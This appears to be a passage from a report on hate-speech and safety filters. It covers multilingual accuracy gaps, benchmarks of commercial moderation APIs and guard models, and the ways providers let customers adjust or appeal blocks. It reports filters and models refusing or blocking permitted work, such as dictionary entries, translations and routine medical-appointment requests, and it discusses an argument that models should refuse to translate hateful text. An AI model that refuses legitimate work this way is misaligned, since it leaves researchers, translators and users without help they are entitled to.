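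The differences in false positives were less convincing. Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard made both kinds of error unusually often in Arabic, where it flagged more harmless sentences than in any other language. But its gap in false positives across the 11 languages was 12.3 points, slightly less than the 12.6 expected by chance. The evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it flags more harmless text there.

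The researchers argue that filters should consider what a message does instead of relying on its vocabulary. They have commercial ties to this approach through Tuteliq, which is developing it. Sabadin and Harding founded the company, and Kingston advises it. The researchers did not test Tuteliq's product or any commercial API.

All three guard models were designed to check requests to a language model against a broad safety policy. Sabadin and colleagues used them to detect hate speech, so the models may make fewer mistakes in their intended role.

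### A filter built for Singapore

Singapore's government technology agency developed its own filter for the way people there write. Singlish, the country's colloquial English, mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares this filter with several commercial ones.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful texts that the filter flags):

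F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on two sets of test texts. RabakBench covers several kinds of harm, including hate, sexual content and self-harm, while SGHateCheck covers only hate speech. A language model translated RabakBench's Tamil texts.

| Filter | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil | SGHateCheck, Singlish | SGHateCheck, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 98.8 | 64.5 |
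| OpenAI | 64.0 | 7.4 | 89.6 | 3.8 |
| AWS | 69.6 | Not supported | 82.2 | Not supported |
| Azure | 66.0 | 48.7 | 76.8 | 75.3 |
| Google | 62.5 | 73.4 | 81.8 | 63.5 |

OpenAI's moderation tool performs much worse in Tamil than in English. Its F1 score of 7.4 on RabakBench's Tamil texts means that it caught about 4% of the harmful ones, assuming everything it flagged was harmful. The equivalent figure for SGHateCheck is about 2%. These results depend on a threshold of 0.5 for every category. A lower threshold might catch considerably more if OpenAI's scores are poorly calibrated in Tamil.

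The other providers don't follow this pattern. Azure did almost equally well in Singlish and Tamil on SGHateCheck, though Microsoft doesn't list Tamil among the languages it trained and tested its filters on. Google did better in Tamil than in Singlish on one set and worse on the other, and on RabakBench it even beat LionGuard 2 in Tamil. A customer therefore can't predict how well a filter will work just from knowing that the text is in Tamil.

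The F1 scores also don't show how many harmless texts a filter flagged. If half of the texts in a test are harmful, a filter that flags every text gets an F1 score of 67. Google's higher score in Tamil could come from recognizing harmful texts better or from flagging more texts overall.

Tan and colleagues also had native speakers write 391 new test cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In Tamil, Azure classified 66.7% correctly, Google 62.0%, LionGuard 2 40.7%, OpenAI 36.1% and AWS 35.2%. But 72 of the 108 Tamil cases were harmful, so a filter that blocked all 108 would also have scored 66.7%. In Malay, blocking everything would have scored about 84%, more than any of the filters scored. With so few harmless cases, this test mainly measures how readily a filter blocks.

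In another experiment, the researchers added random misspellings and changes in punctuation and capitalisation to the Singlish texts. OpenAI's score dropped from 64.0 to 52.2, while LionGuard 2's dropped by only 1.5 points. Inconsistent spelling in regional languages may cause similar drops, although nobody ran this experiment in Tamil.

LionGuard 2 is a small classifier, and its advantage comes mostly from local training data. Trained only on public English datasets, it had an average F1 score of 45.3. Trained only on comments from Singaporean websites, it scored 80.3, and adding the English data raised the score only to 81.5.

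Adding machine-translated training data made the classifier worse at Tamil. When Tan and colleagues trained it on Singlish comments alone, its F1 score in Tamil on RabakBench was 50.9. The score fell to 23.1 when they added Malay and Tamil translations of the comments, produced by GPT-4o mini. After reviewing the translations, they suspected that some had softened insults or missed their context.

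LionGuard 2's developers ran the comparison themselves in 2025. AWS has since added Tamil to its broader Standard version.

### A guard model for Indian languages

*IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model for ten Indian languages and English. Its training data covers attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, general harms such as violence, and harms specific to Indian society, including attacks based on caste and religion.

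Bramhecha and colleagues' model had an F1 score for judging prompts, here on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.891 in English, 0.872 in Tamil, and 0.879 on average across the Indian languages. CultureGuard, the earlier model by Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA, scored 0.860 in English and 0.818 in Tamil on the same test. Bramhecha and colleagues didn't compare their model with any commercial filter.

The guard model scored 0.839 in Nepali and 0.753 in Konkani, a language of India's west coast, although it had no safety training in either. Some of what a guard model learns evidently carries over to related languages, but not equally well.

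The small gap between English and Tamil is encouraging, but the test may have been easier than real use. The researchers used Google Translate to produce data in the ten languages, translating general harms from English and harms specific to Indian society from Hindi. Both the training and test texts came from this process, and Tamil speakers may use insults and spellings that never appear in translated text.

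The model did somewhat worse on harms specific to India, with an average F1 score for prompts of 0.852, compared with 0.867 for general harms. The paper gives no separate result for caste abuse, so a developer can't tell how many caste slurs the model catches.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one published example, a Marathi speaker asks for help with an essay supporting British rule in India. The dataset labels this request unsafe under "Hate/Identity Hate". A model that follows this label would block a student preparing for a history debate.

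The paper claims that IndicGuard rejected no harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of harmless questions that look dangerous. However, the reported percentages imply that the researchers counted only one prompt as safe. The overall accuracy of 58.67% matches 264 correct answers out of 450, and the 58.57% accuracy on unsafe prompts matches 263 out of 449. A false-positive rate of 0% on a single prompt doesn't show that the model can tell harmless questions from harmful ones.

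### What has been tested on commercial filters

Hartmann and colleagues noted in 2025 that research on commercial moderation APIs was still limited. Apart from the Singapore study, the closest thing to a matched comparison is for German, which has far more training data than Tamil.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. It compared the scores of German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with those of their machine translations into English. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. With a threshold of 0.7, a website would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English.

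The translations might have been politer than the originals, so the researchers repeated the experiment with Italian tweets. Translating these into English barely changed their scores, while translating them into German produced a bias similar to the one in the first experiment. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. Rude tweets or softened translations are therefore unlikely to explain all of the bias.

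Nogara and colleagues found no particular words responsible for the high scores. But in German, the ten most common exact scores made up more than 10% of the total, while the scores in other languages formed a smooth distribution. They suspect a fault in the model. A gap between English and another language can therefore arise even when a provider has plenty of data.

These tests took place in 2022 and 2023, and researchers will soon be unable to repeat them because Perspective API will close after 31 December 2026 (Perspective API, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for research that relied on the service for measurement.

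Filters can also interfere with research on other subjects. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models for Indian languages, researchers sent toxic Hindi prompts to several models. Safeguards on commercial APIs blocked prompts, so the researchers couldn't measure how the underlying models would respond. The blocked prompts would have been the most useful results for a study of filters.

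No published study appears to have tested commercial filters on slurs in English and a regional language that native speakers rated equally offensive. Patel and colleagues compared swear words in eight languages, but they tested the replies of open models, not commercial filters. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) compared how language models and moderation systems treat proud and hostile uses of the same slurs. Members of the communities concerned judged the examples, as a fair comparison requires, but all three slurs were English.

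A reliable matched test would need many different slurs, though not many API requests. With 20 pairs of slurs, a tester could write ten harmful sentences for each slur, giving 200 harmful texts per language, and another 200 harmless ones that quote or define the same slurs. But a filter that doesn't recognise a slur will probably miss it in most of the ten sentences, so the results would be closer to 20 independent cases than to 200. Native speakers may struggle to find enough pairs that are equally offensive in both languages.

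## False positives for people who study or discuss offensive language

Lexicographers, court translators and hate speech researchers send slurs to APIs without insulting anyone. Their texts often contain the same string as an attack, and sometimes a complete attack. To distinguish these texts from actual attacks, a filter or model needs information that may be elsewhere in the text or missing from it.

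### One word in five harmless contexts

The Spanish word "zorra" means a female fox and is also an insult for a woman, roughly "slut". The following invented examples use it once as an attack and then in five harmless ways.

| Context | Text | What would distinguish it from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Go home, zorra. | – |
| Definition | Zorra: a female fox; also an insult for a woman. | The form of a dictionary entry |
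| Quotation | The witness heard him call her a zorra. | Who said the word, and why the writer repeats it |
| Translation | Translate into English: "Vete a casa, zorra." | The instruction, and what the translation is for |
| Counter-speech | Nobody is a zorra for going out at night. | The writer's attitude, and the message it answers |
| Reclaimed slur | I'm a zorra and proud of it. | Who is speaking, and to whom |

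A word list that includes "zorra" matches all six. A classifier could recognise the definition from the text alone if the app sends the whole entry and not just the headword. The quotation is harder to classify because "The witness heard him" suggests a report, but a writer can also repeat an insult with approval, as in "He called her a zorra, and he was right."

Translation requests can cause false positives in both the prompt and the output. The prompt contains a complete verbal attack, and only the instruction before it shows that the user wants a translation. A correct translation is "Go home, slut", with no instruction or quotation marks. A filter that checks only the output receives the same text as if the model had insulted the user.

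Whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable usually depends on facts outside the text, and even those may not settle the question, because the community may have no agreed standard for a filter to apply. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes the dispute over "Zorra", Spain's entry for the Eurovision Song Contest. The prime minister defended the song, while women's rights groups objected to how often it repeats the word. In the United States, an Asian American rock band won a Supreme Court case over registering a slur as its trademark, and many Asian American organisations disagreed with the ruling.

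Boicel also tried slurs in GPT-4's chat interface, starting in September 2023. A quotation that contained a slur for Black people, from a speech by the civil rights leader Malcolm X, produced a content warning and no information about the speaker or the speech. Slurs for Asian people produced fewer warnings. Boicel calls these experiments unscientific, and they tested an old model, but a history student might ask about a quotation like this one.

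### Mistaking a reply for the insult it answers

Gligorić and colleagues measured how often language models confuse use and mention. They paired each of a set of hateful statements with a reply by a human expert. One statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats the claim to trace it to medieval stereotypes. Across all their pairs, including some about misinformation, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

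When the researchers asked whether each text used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 wrongly classified 20% of the replies as uses and 4.4% of the hateful statements as mentions. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 6.8% of the replies and 20% of the hateful statements. The samples were small, so GPT-4's 20% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

The researchers then asked whether each text was hate speech. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, and the toxicity score from Google's Perspective flagged 20%. Perspective's insult score flagged only 4.4% of the replies but missed 61.1% of the hateful statements, so a developer who chose it to protect counter-speech would let most hateful statements through.

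Confusing use with mention seems to cause some of these errors. Across replies to hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it had classified as uses and 4.5% of those it had correctly classified as mentions. Prompts that explained the difference between use and mention also reduced the errors. This is better evidence of a causal link than the gap between the two rates, because some replies may be hard to interpret, which would lead to both mistakes without one causing the other.

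These results are for models from 2023 and earlier, but the newer guard models in the 11-language comparison also flagged many harmless sentences, including counter-speech.

### What five commercial services flagged

In the largest test of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five moderation APIs between March and August 2024. All the texts were in English and came from four existing datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts.

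The table shows results for two of the datasets. HateXplain consists of short texts, while the comments in Civil Comments average 48 words. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: AUC | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 0.87 | 17.1% |
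| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 0.67 | 20.4% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 0.52 | 58.4% |

Even the best service flagged two in five harmless texts in HateXplain. HateXplain is a dataset for studying hate speech, so its harmless texts often concern the same groups and use the same vocabulary as its hateful ones. The figures therefore greatly overstate how often a customer service chatbot would see false positives, but they may be about right for a researcher or lexicographer.

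All five services flagged fewer harmless texts in Civil Comments, possibly because its comments are longer and provide more context. Perspective had a further advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, also published the dataset. Dictionary definitions and subtitles are usually much shorter than 48 words.

OpenAI's AUC of 0.87 suggests that a higher threshold would have avoided flagging many harmless texts without missing too many hateful ones. Google's AUC of 0.52 is barely better than chance, so changing the threshold would probably have helped little. Google missed only 4% of the hateful texts because it flagged nearly everything.

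The most extreme case comes from 400 texts about Jewish people taken from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly veiled hate speech. Half were hateful and half were harmless. Google flagged 385 of them. Even if these included all 200 hateful texts, the other 185 were harmless, so Google flagged at least 92.5% of the harmless texts. Its flags therefore barely helped to distinguish antisemitic texts from harmless ones about Jewish people.

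ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and Hartmann and colleagues disagreed with its labels more often than with those of the other dataset they checked by hand. But they used only examples that human annotators had reviewed, and a few wrong labels couldn't explain such a lopsided result.

#### Swapping one group for another

Texts about one group may have a high false-positive rate because of the group's name or because those texts are harder to judge. To separate the two explanations, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for the group in each sentence.

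They prepared 34 pairs of neutral words, each with one word for a minority and one for the corresponding majority. They put these into 25,738 pairs of simple template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. For each pair they calculated

d = s(majority) − s(minority)

where s is the score for hate. If d is negative, the word for the minority has raised the score.

If "My neighbour is straight" scores 0.20 and "My neighbour is gay" scores 0.44, then d is −0.24, the average the researchers report for "gay". With a threshold of 0.40, a filter would block the second sentence and pass the first, although neither is hateful. The broader label "LGBTQ+" had a much smaller average effect, at −0.05, so a writer's choice between two respectful terms could determine whether a text passes.

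Every service gave higher scores to sentences about LGBTQ people than to sentences about the majority, in both sets of sentences. Amazon's service also gave considerably higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews. Scores for sentences about Latino people were mostly lower than for the majority, and the services were also more likely to miss hate against them. OpenAI's tool showed the least bias overall.

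The swaps had less effect on hateful sentences, probably because those already scored close to the maximum. False positives therefore mainly affect harmless texts, such as an encyclopedia article about antisemitism, which has to name Jews, or a study of homophobic slurs, which has to name gay people.

The bias probably comes from training data like HateXplain, in which 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral words for minorities are labelled hate speech.

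Google flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, even though swapping the word for Muslims into a text had no large effect on its score. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words the swaps didn't cover, such as "Islam", triggered the flags.

#### Reading the false positives by hand

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen and assigned a likely cause to each, using estimates of how much each word had contributed to the score. Plain descriptive statements made up 35% of Google's false positives, and 27% of Microsoft's were neutral sentences in which only the group's name had raised the score. Slurs in texts that weren't hateful accounted for 5% to 23%, depending on the service, and counter-speech for 6% to 9%. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Google's or Perspective's.

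These figures are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. Counter-speech may account for only 6% because the datasets contain little of it, so the figure doesn't show that the services rarely block counter-speech by mistake.

The readers judged 13% of Perspective's "false positives" and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and were unsure about another 11% and 13%, respectively. The true false-positive rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones, but not nearly low enough to change the conclusion.

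#### Which of the five services remain

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, and Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027. Microsoft had deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit's tests began, and its replacement is Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service combined a built-in list of terms with classifiers that supported only English, whereas the new one supports several languages.

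OpenAI introduced its current moderation model in September 2024, just after the tests ended. Judging by its documentation, Amazon's service seems to have changed least. AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documents the toxicity check, and in *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, AWS closes only three other features to new customers, one of which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The Google model in the audit, text-moderation-001, dates from March 2023. The audit's results for that model don't apply to Gemini's filters, a separate system.

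The exact percentages are therefore out of date, but a customer can still repeat the word swaps on a current service with a few dozen sentences.

### Translating a dataset into Filipino

The Spanish lesson plan that Gemini wouldn't translate was part of a much larger collection of texts for Filipino. *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST* describes a second failure from the same collection, with a different error code.

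Gemini blocked a reading-comprehension exercise with the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, although the user had set every adjustable filter to block nothing. In the exercise, a homeless man on a train complains in crude language that cameras watch people even in their most private moments, and the narrator observes the other passengers. The reader has to explain why a businessman fidgeted with his wedding ring.

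The user suspected that the system had mistaken the text for child sexual abuse material or dangerous activity. The first guess is plausible because the businessman in the story stares at a woman whom the narrator calls a "girl", but nobody in the thread confirmed it. The user added that many other texts with sexual, violent or drug-related content had also failed, and that removing them one by one would be cumbersome.

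Leaving out the blocked texts, the obvious shortcut, would keep the Filipino collection's polite dialogues and school exercises but reduce the number of stories in which people swear. A model trained on it would have fewer examples of how Filipinos talk when they are angry. A filter later trained on the collection would also have few harmless examples of crude language to learn from.

### Paraphrases that lose the insult

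Outright refusals can be rare even when almost every text contains offensive language. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 slurs, vulgar words and other expressions from specialised dictionaries, then searched a large collection of web pages and found 23,347 sentences containing them. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each sentence three times. The model refused 232 of the 70,041 attempts (0.33%), mostly when the original sentence was extremely offensive.

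The paraphrases often lacked the slur, so a lexicographer who concludes that the model handles slurs well may be mistaken. One original sentence asks about the risk of HIV and addresses the reader with a slur for gay men. Two of its three paraphrases replaced the slur with "individual", and the third began "Hey there".

To measure this softening, the researchers had ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rate a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. The raters didn't know which was which. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). For each level, the researchers calculated the average change from the original to the paraphrase.

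| Level of the original | Average change |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 |
| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 |
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 |

A typical taboo sentence therefore ended up between informal and derogatory. Some of this change is an artefact of the scale, because sentences at either end can only move toward the middle. That may be why polite sentences appear to have become slightly ruder. But taboo sentences dropped about ten times as far as polite ones rose, so most of their drop is probably real.

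The instruction asked only for a paraphrase and didn't mention tone, and a more exact instruction might have preserved more. Still, Ferrara and colleagues show why counting refusals isn't enough: a researcher can see a refusal but may mistake a softened sentence for a successful result.

Softening is especially harmful when researchers use paraphrases to enlarge a training set for a hate speech classifier. They would normally give each paraphrase the same label as its original. If the original was hateful and the paraphrase is polite, the classifier trains on a polite sentence labeled "hateful" and may learn to flag more harmless text.

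### A study that dropped the refused texts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models change people's opinions when editing social media posts. The study was not about offensive language. The researchers gave nine models posts on abortion, feminism, atheism and other disputed subjects, and told them to improve the writing but preserve the meaning.

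The models refused to edit some of the posts that contained hate speech or other offensive language. The researchers used another language model to find these refusals and removed them "to avoid biasing our results". Depending on the model, they removed from 0.32% (Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) to 8.89% (OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) of the results for Twitter posts, and from 0.07% to 1.11% for arguments from web pages, which the models had to turn into posts.

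Removing refusals was reasonable, because an apology from the model isn't an edited post and expresses no view on abortion to measure. But removing them can introduce another bias. If gpt-oss-20b refused mainly the angriest posts, its results describe how it edits calmer ones. The comparison between models is also slightly uneven, because gpt-oss-20b lost far more posts than Qwen3-32B.

As with the paraphrases, the silent changes were larger than the gaps. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused about 1% of the Twitter posts. But when it edited posts that opposed feminism, the researchers' classifiers labeled 60.8% of the results as supporting feminism. The classifiers were about 82% accurate on this subject, so some of the apparent reversals are errors. Only 0.4% of posts changed in the other direction.

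### How missing texts distort a comparison

Blocks and refusals remove harsh texts more often than mild ones, and may do so more in one language than in another. This does more harm than losing a random sample of texts, which would do little.

In a made-up example, a researcher asks a model to identify the harsh posts among 1,000 in English and 1,000 in Tamil. Each set contains 100 harsh posts. A filter blocks 60% of the harsh English posts, 10% of the harsh Tamil posts, and 2% of the mild posts in each language.

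| | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh posts collected | 100 | 100 |
| Harsh posts blocked | 60 | 10 |
| Mild posts blocked | 18 | 18 |
| Posts left | 922 | 972 |
| Harsh posts left | 40 | 90 |
| Harsh share of the posts left | 4.3% | 9.3% |

The researcher would conclude that Tamil speakers write more than twice as many harsh posts as English speakers, when the only difference is in the filter. If the filter blocked more in Tamil than in English, the researcher would instead conclude that Tamil speakers write fewer harsh posts.

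The researcher can guard against this by calculating the lowest and highest possible shares. If n is the number of posts collected, h the number of harsh posts left and m the number missing, the true share lies between

h / n and (h + m) / n

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing posts is harsh, and the upper limit assumes that all of them are. In English, h is 40 and m is 78, so the true share is between 4.0% and 11.8%. In Tamil, it is between 9.0% and 11.8%. The two ranges overlap, so the data don't show any difference between the languages.

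The width of the range equals the share of missing texts. With 0.33% missing, as in the paraphrasing study, an overall percentage can be off by at most a third of a point, and with 8.89% missing, by almost nine points. Even a small overall loss can matter a great deal to a study of the most extreme slurs, because nearly all the missing texts may contain them.

Researchers have to record every block and refusal by language to calculate these limits. Reading a sample of the missing texts would narrow the range. Neither step reveals softened texts, which researchers have to find by comparing the output with the original.

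### The case for refusing to translate hateful text

Some researchers think models refuse too little in such tasks. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should stop when a harmless task, such as translating or summarising, turns out to involve harmful material. They compare the model with a professional translator, citing an international translators' association whose code of ethics, as they describe it, requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest.

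The argument has some force, because a text that describes ways to bully people can do new damage once French speakers can read it, even if the translator added nothing. A model that checks only the instruction will accept "translate this" whatever text follows.

Chu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and sent all the combinations to nine current models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Translation led to harmful output most often, for 51.2% of the texts on average. The models handled hate speech most cautiously. A hateful text led to harmful output in 0.9 of the nine tasks on average, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence.

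In this study, "harmful output" means output that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. An accurate translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the tool should flag it, and the study counts it as a failure. But that translation is useful to a court that needs to know what a defendant wrote, or to someone who has received a threat in a language they can't read.

The figures for hate may also be too low. The models had to translate into traditional Chinese, so the tool had to detect hate in Chinese, and any hateful translation it missed counted as harmless. The researchers also used the tool to select the texts. A language model without safety training wrote 2,500 candidates, and the researchers kept only those the tool flagged, so hate that the tool tends to miss was less likely to enter the study. In a check of 600 responses, the tool's labels matched those of human annotators about 81%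 of the time.

The comparison with translators doesn't settle the question either, because whether a translation harms the public interest depends partly on who wants it and why. A human translator can ask, but an API usually receives the text without that information. The information matters a lot for a slur, because the same sentence can be evidence in a trial or a message to the victim. It matters less for weapon instructions, which are just as usable whoever requested the translation. Website moderators have the same need as courts, and many of the models that Im and colleagues tested already refused to help them make abusive comments polite.

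Chu and colleagues partly accept this. They say their study had no wrongful refusals because all their texts were severe violations, but that such refusals could occur if a text were "simply explaining the meaning of a discriminatory term" without directing it at anyone. In one of their examples, a model's response listed several racist slurs and advised against using them, and both the human annotators and OpenAI's tool judged it harmless.

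In a smaller experiment, the researchers told six older models to check each of 94 hateful texts for violations before translating it. Five of the models then produced harmful translations for fewer than 5% of the texts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 100% to 27.7%. The models could evidently recognise much of the hate when told to look for it. But the experiment included no dictionary entries, court records or counter-speech, so nobody knows how many of those the same instruction would have blocked.

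## Error messages, settings and appeals

A customer who disagrees with a block can report the error, asking the provider to review that one decision and perhaps correct the filter. The customer can also apply for an exemption, which weakens or removes a filter for future requests. An appeal contests a penalty against the account, such as a warning or suspension, and does not change the filter.

If an API blocks one of a lexicographer's dictionary entries, reporting it may be enough. If it blocks hundreds, an exemption would help more, and if the blocks have led to a warning, the lexicographer also has to appeal.

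| Provider | What customers can change | Where to report a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Thresholds for hate speech and four other categories | No route in its safety guides |
| Microsoft | Severity thresholds, custom lists | Azure support |
| OpenAI | How their own app uses moderation scores | OpenAI Support |
| Anthropic | No thresholds; vetted users can ask for exemptions | API support |
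| Alibaba (Qwen Cloud) | The word list in some speech recognition models | No route in its moderation guide |

### Google's codes and ratings

When the Gemini API blocks a request, the developer gets a code and a short message. Google uses the code "safety" for both prompts and responses. The codes "blocklist", "prohibited_content" and "jailbreak" (an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules) apply only to prompts. Google's sample message mentions "harmful content" and includes a request to change the input, but doesn't identify the word responsible. In AI Studio, a developer can enter the prompt and hold the pointer over "Content blocked" to see the category of harm and its estimated probability.

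Google Cloud's version of the API returns numerical scores. In Google's example of a blocked response, the probability score is 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for hate speech, so the developer can rule out hate speech as the cause. By default, this version blocks a response if either its probability or its severity reaches the threshold, whereas the Gemini API uses only probability. One service could therefore block a response that the other allows.

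A single test can mislead because the model may write something different each time. Google's documentation gives several sample results for a prompt asking for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, all with the same filter settings. The filter blocked responses with harassment probability scores of 0.72 and 0.46 and allowed one with a score below 0.001.

Turning off a Google Cloud filter also turns off its scores. Developers who want to study the scores can instead use the BLOCK_NONE setting, which blocks nothing but still returns them, although Google doesn't offer it to everyone. Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so tests of these filters should stay valid until the developer changes models. It makes no such commitment for the filters that customers can't adjust.

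The code PROHIBITED_CONTENT belongs to those fixed filters. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it "usually" means child sexual abuse material, but users have also reported it for a Turkish greeting and for the reading exercise about a man on a train. Google doesn't list what other content the code may cover. A developer who gets it shouldn't conclude that Google has accused anyone of a crime, and shouldn't show the code to the person who typed the text.

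Google acknowledges that its filters sometimes block harmless content and recommends testing different settings, which doesn't help when a filter can't be adjusted. Neither of Google's two safety guides describes a way to dispute a block, so users are left to complain on forums, as the Filipino translator did.

### Microsoft's settings and who can turn them off

Azure's error details give a separate result for each category, although the main message is only an instruction to modify the prompt and retry. In chat requests, the classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm check only the latest user message by default, so a slur earlier in the conversation is unlikely to explain a blocked prompt.

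Any customer can change the severity at which Azure blocks a text. The standard configuration isn't editable, so the customer has to create a new one and assign it to a model. According to Microsoft, customers can make the controls for the four main categories less strict but can't remove them without approval. They can also have Azure return severity ratings for texts it doesn't block, so they can measure the effect of a looser setting before switching to it. Azure lets developers choose a configuration for each request, so a dictionary app could use one for definitions and a stricter one for its chatbot.

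To turn a filter partly or completely off, customers have to apply for what Microsoft calls modified guardrails. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or in an eligible programme. It also says "it is not possible to become a managed customer" at this time.

This rule excludes some people with a good reason to apply. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) described a start-up that had to process sensitive discussions and had already set its filters to block only high-severity text. A prompt still failed after the company removed everything that anyone might misinterpret. Microsoft rejected its application as "Unmanaged" and said it wasn't accepting applications for managed status.

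Hussein (2025), in *Managed customers*, had an application rejected with the same one-word answer. Hussein's company belonged to Microsoft's programme for start-ups and believed it had a customer manager, but its reason for applying was weaker. It wanted to remove the filter because replies took about 50 seconds to begin, yet Microsoft estimates that each check adds only 50 to 100 milliseconds. The answer didn't mention this, so the company couldn't learn from it that the delay probably had another cause.

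A university dictionary project without a Microsoft account team can't apply for unfiltered access, however well it can justify its work. Microsoft may have a sensible reason to limit this access to customers it knows, but having an account team reflects a customer's business relationship with Microsoft, not the purpose of its requests.

An exemption also doesn't stop the model from refusing. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that a model declined ordinary requests about medical appointments and job listings, although the filters for violence and self-harm were at their loosest setting. A Microsoft moderator recommended applying for modified guardrails and also suggested trying older models. The second suggestion seems more promising, because the user received a written apology, which looks more like a refusal by the model than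 a block by the filter. Another forum member replied that moving the model to a different Azure region solved the problem. Nobody established why, but the case is a reason to record the region when reporting an error.

Advice on Microsoft's forum can contradict its documentation. In *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026), a moderator said that nobody can fully turn off content filtering, though Microsoft has a form for applying to do so.

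### A custom list for a Cantonese word

Custom blocklists can catch harmful text that the standard filters miss. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist with Azure OpenAI* recommends them for terms specific to a customer's needs and describes the standard filters as sufficient for most other purposes. But when the developer henry_coding101 submitted a Cantonese word for cutting one's wrists, the filters classified it as safe.

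The developer created a list with one entry, a regular expression covering three ways of writing the verb. The list blocked prompts immediately. The error showed that the prompt had passed all the standard categories and matched only the developer's own list.

The list didn't work on outputs. When GPT-4o mini wrote the word in a reply, the API returned the complete text with an error code and the note "The contents are not filtered". This suggests the output check failed to run, not that it approved the word.

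The model's reply was also wrong, because it explained the word as clapping one's hands to show appreciation or keep time to music. Both the classifier and the model had missed a reference to self-harm, and an app for people in distress might have responded with information about applause. The forum's answers suggested checking the regular expression, the settings and the logs, but none identified the cause.

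A custom list can only add blocks, so it can't unblock a harmless word. The moderator in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* nevertheless suggested using one for phrases that the filter wrongly blocked. If the French developer had added the words for formal and informal address to one, Azure would have blocked the instruction every time.

### Reporting a wrong block to Microsoft

In its guide to false positives, Microsoft advises customers to compare the text with its definitions, then try other severity settings or build their own category. If none of this works, they can send the support team a description of the text, its context, the reason it was flagged, an explanation of the mistake, the changes they have tried, and logs or screenshots. Microsoft uses this information to pass the problem to the appropriate team but sets no deadline for an answer.

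Rota's complaint shows how useful a matched example can be. The developer ran a telephone assistant that answered questions about vaccines from public-health documents. "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?" worked, but "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" failed with a content filter error. The caller was asking about a false claim rather than making it. The first two questions were also about vaccines, so the subject alone can't explain the block.

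The Microsoft moderator suggested rephrasing and adding context. A volunteer recommended that the app rewrite such questions in neutral clinical language before sending them. This might get the caller an answer, but it would be a poor solution for a court translator or lexicographer, who can't replace the words they are working on.

People can also report content that filters miss. In an answer to Cormack (2026), *I would like guidance on the correct Microsoft channel for submitting feedback*, a moderator gave an email address for reporting content that Azure OpenAI should have filtered. People can use it without an Azure subscription, so a Tamil speaker who sees a chatbot repeat a slur could write to Microsoft.

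### OpenAI's "invalid prompt"

OpenAI's API sometimes returns the code "invalid_prompt" with a message that the prompt may violate the usage policy. OpenAI's published list of error codes for developers does not include this code.

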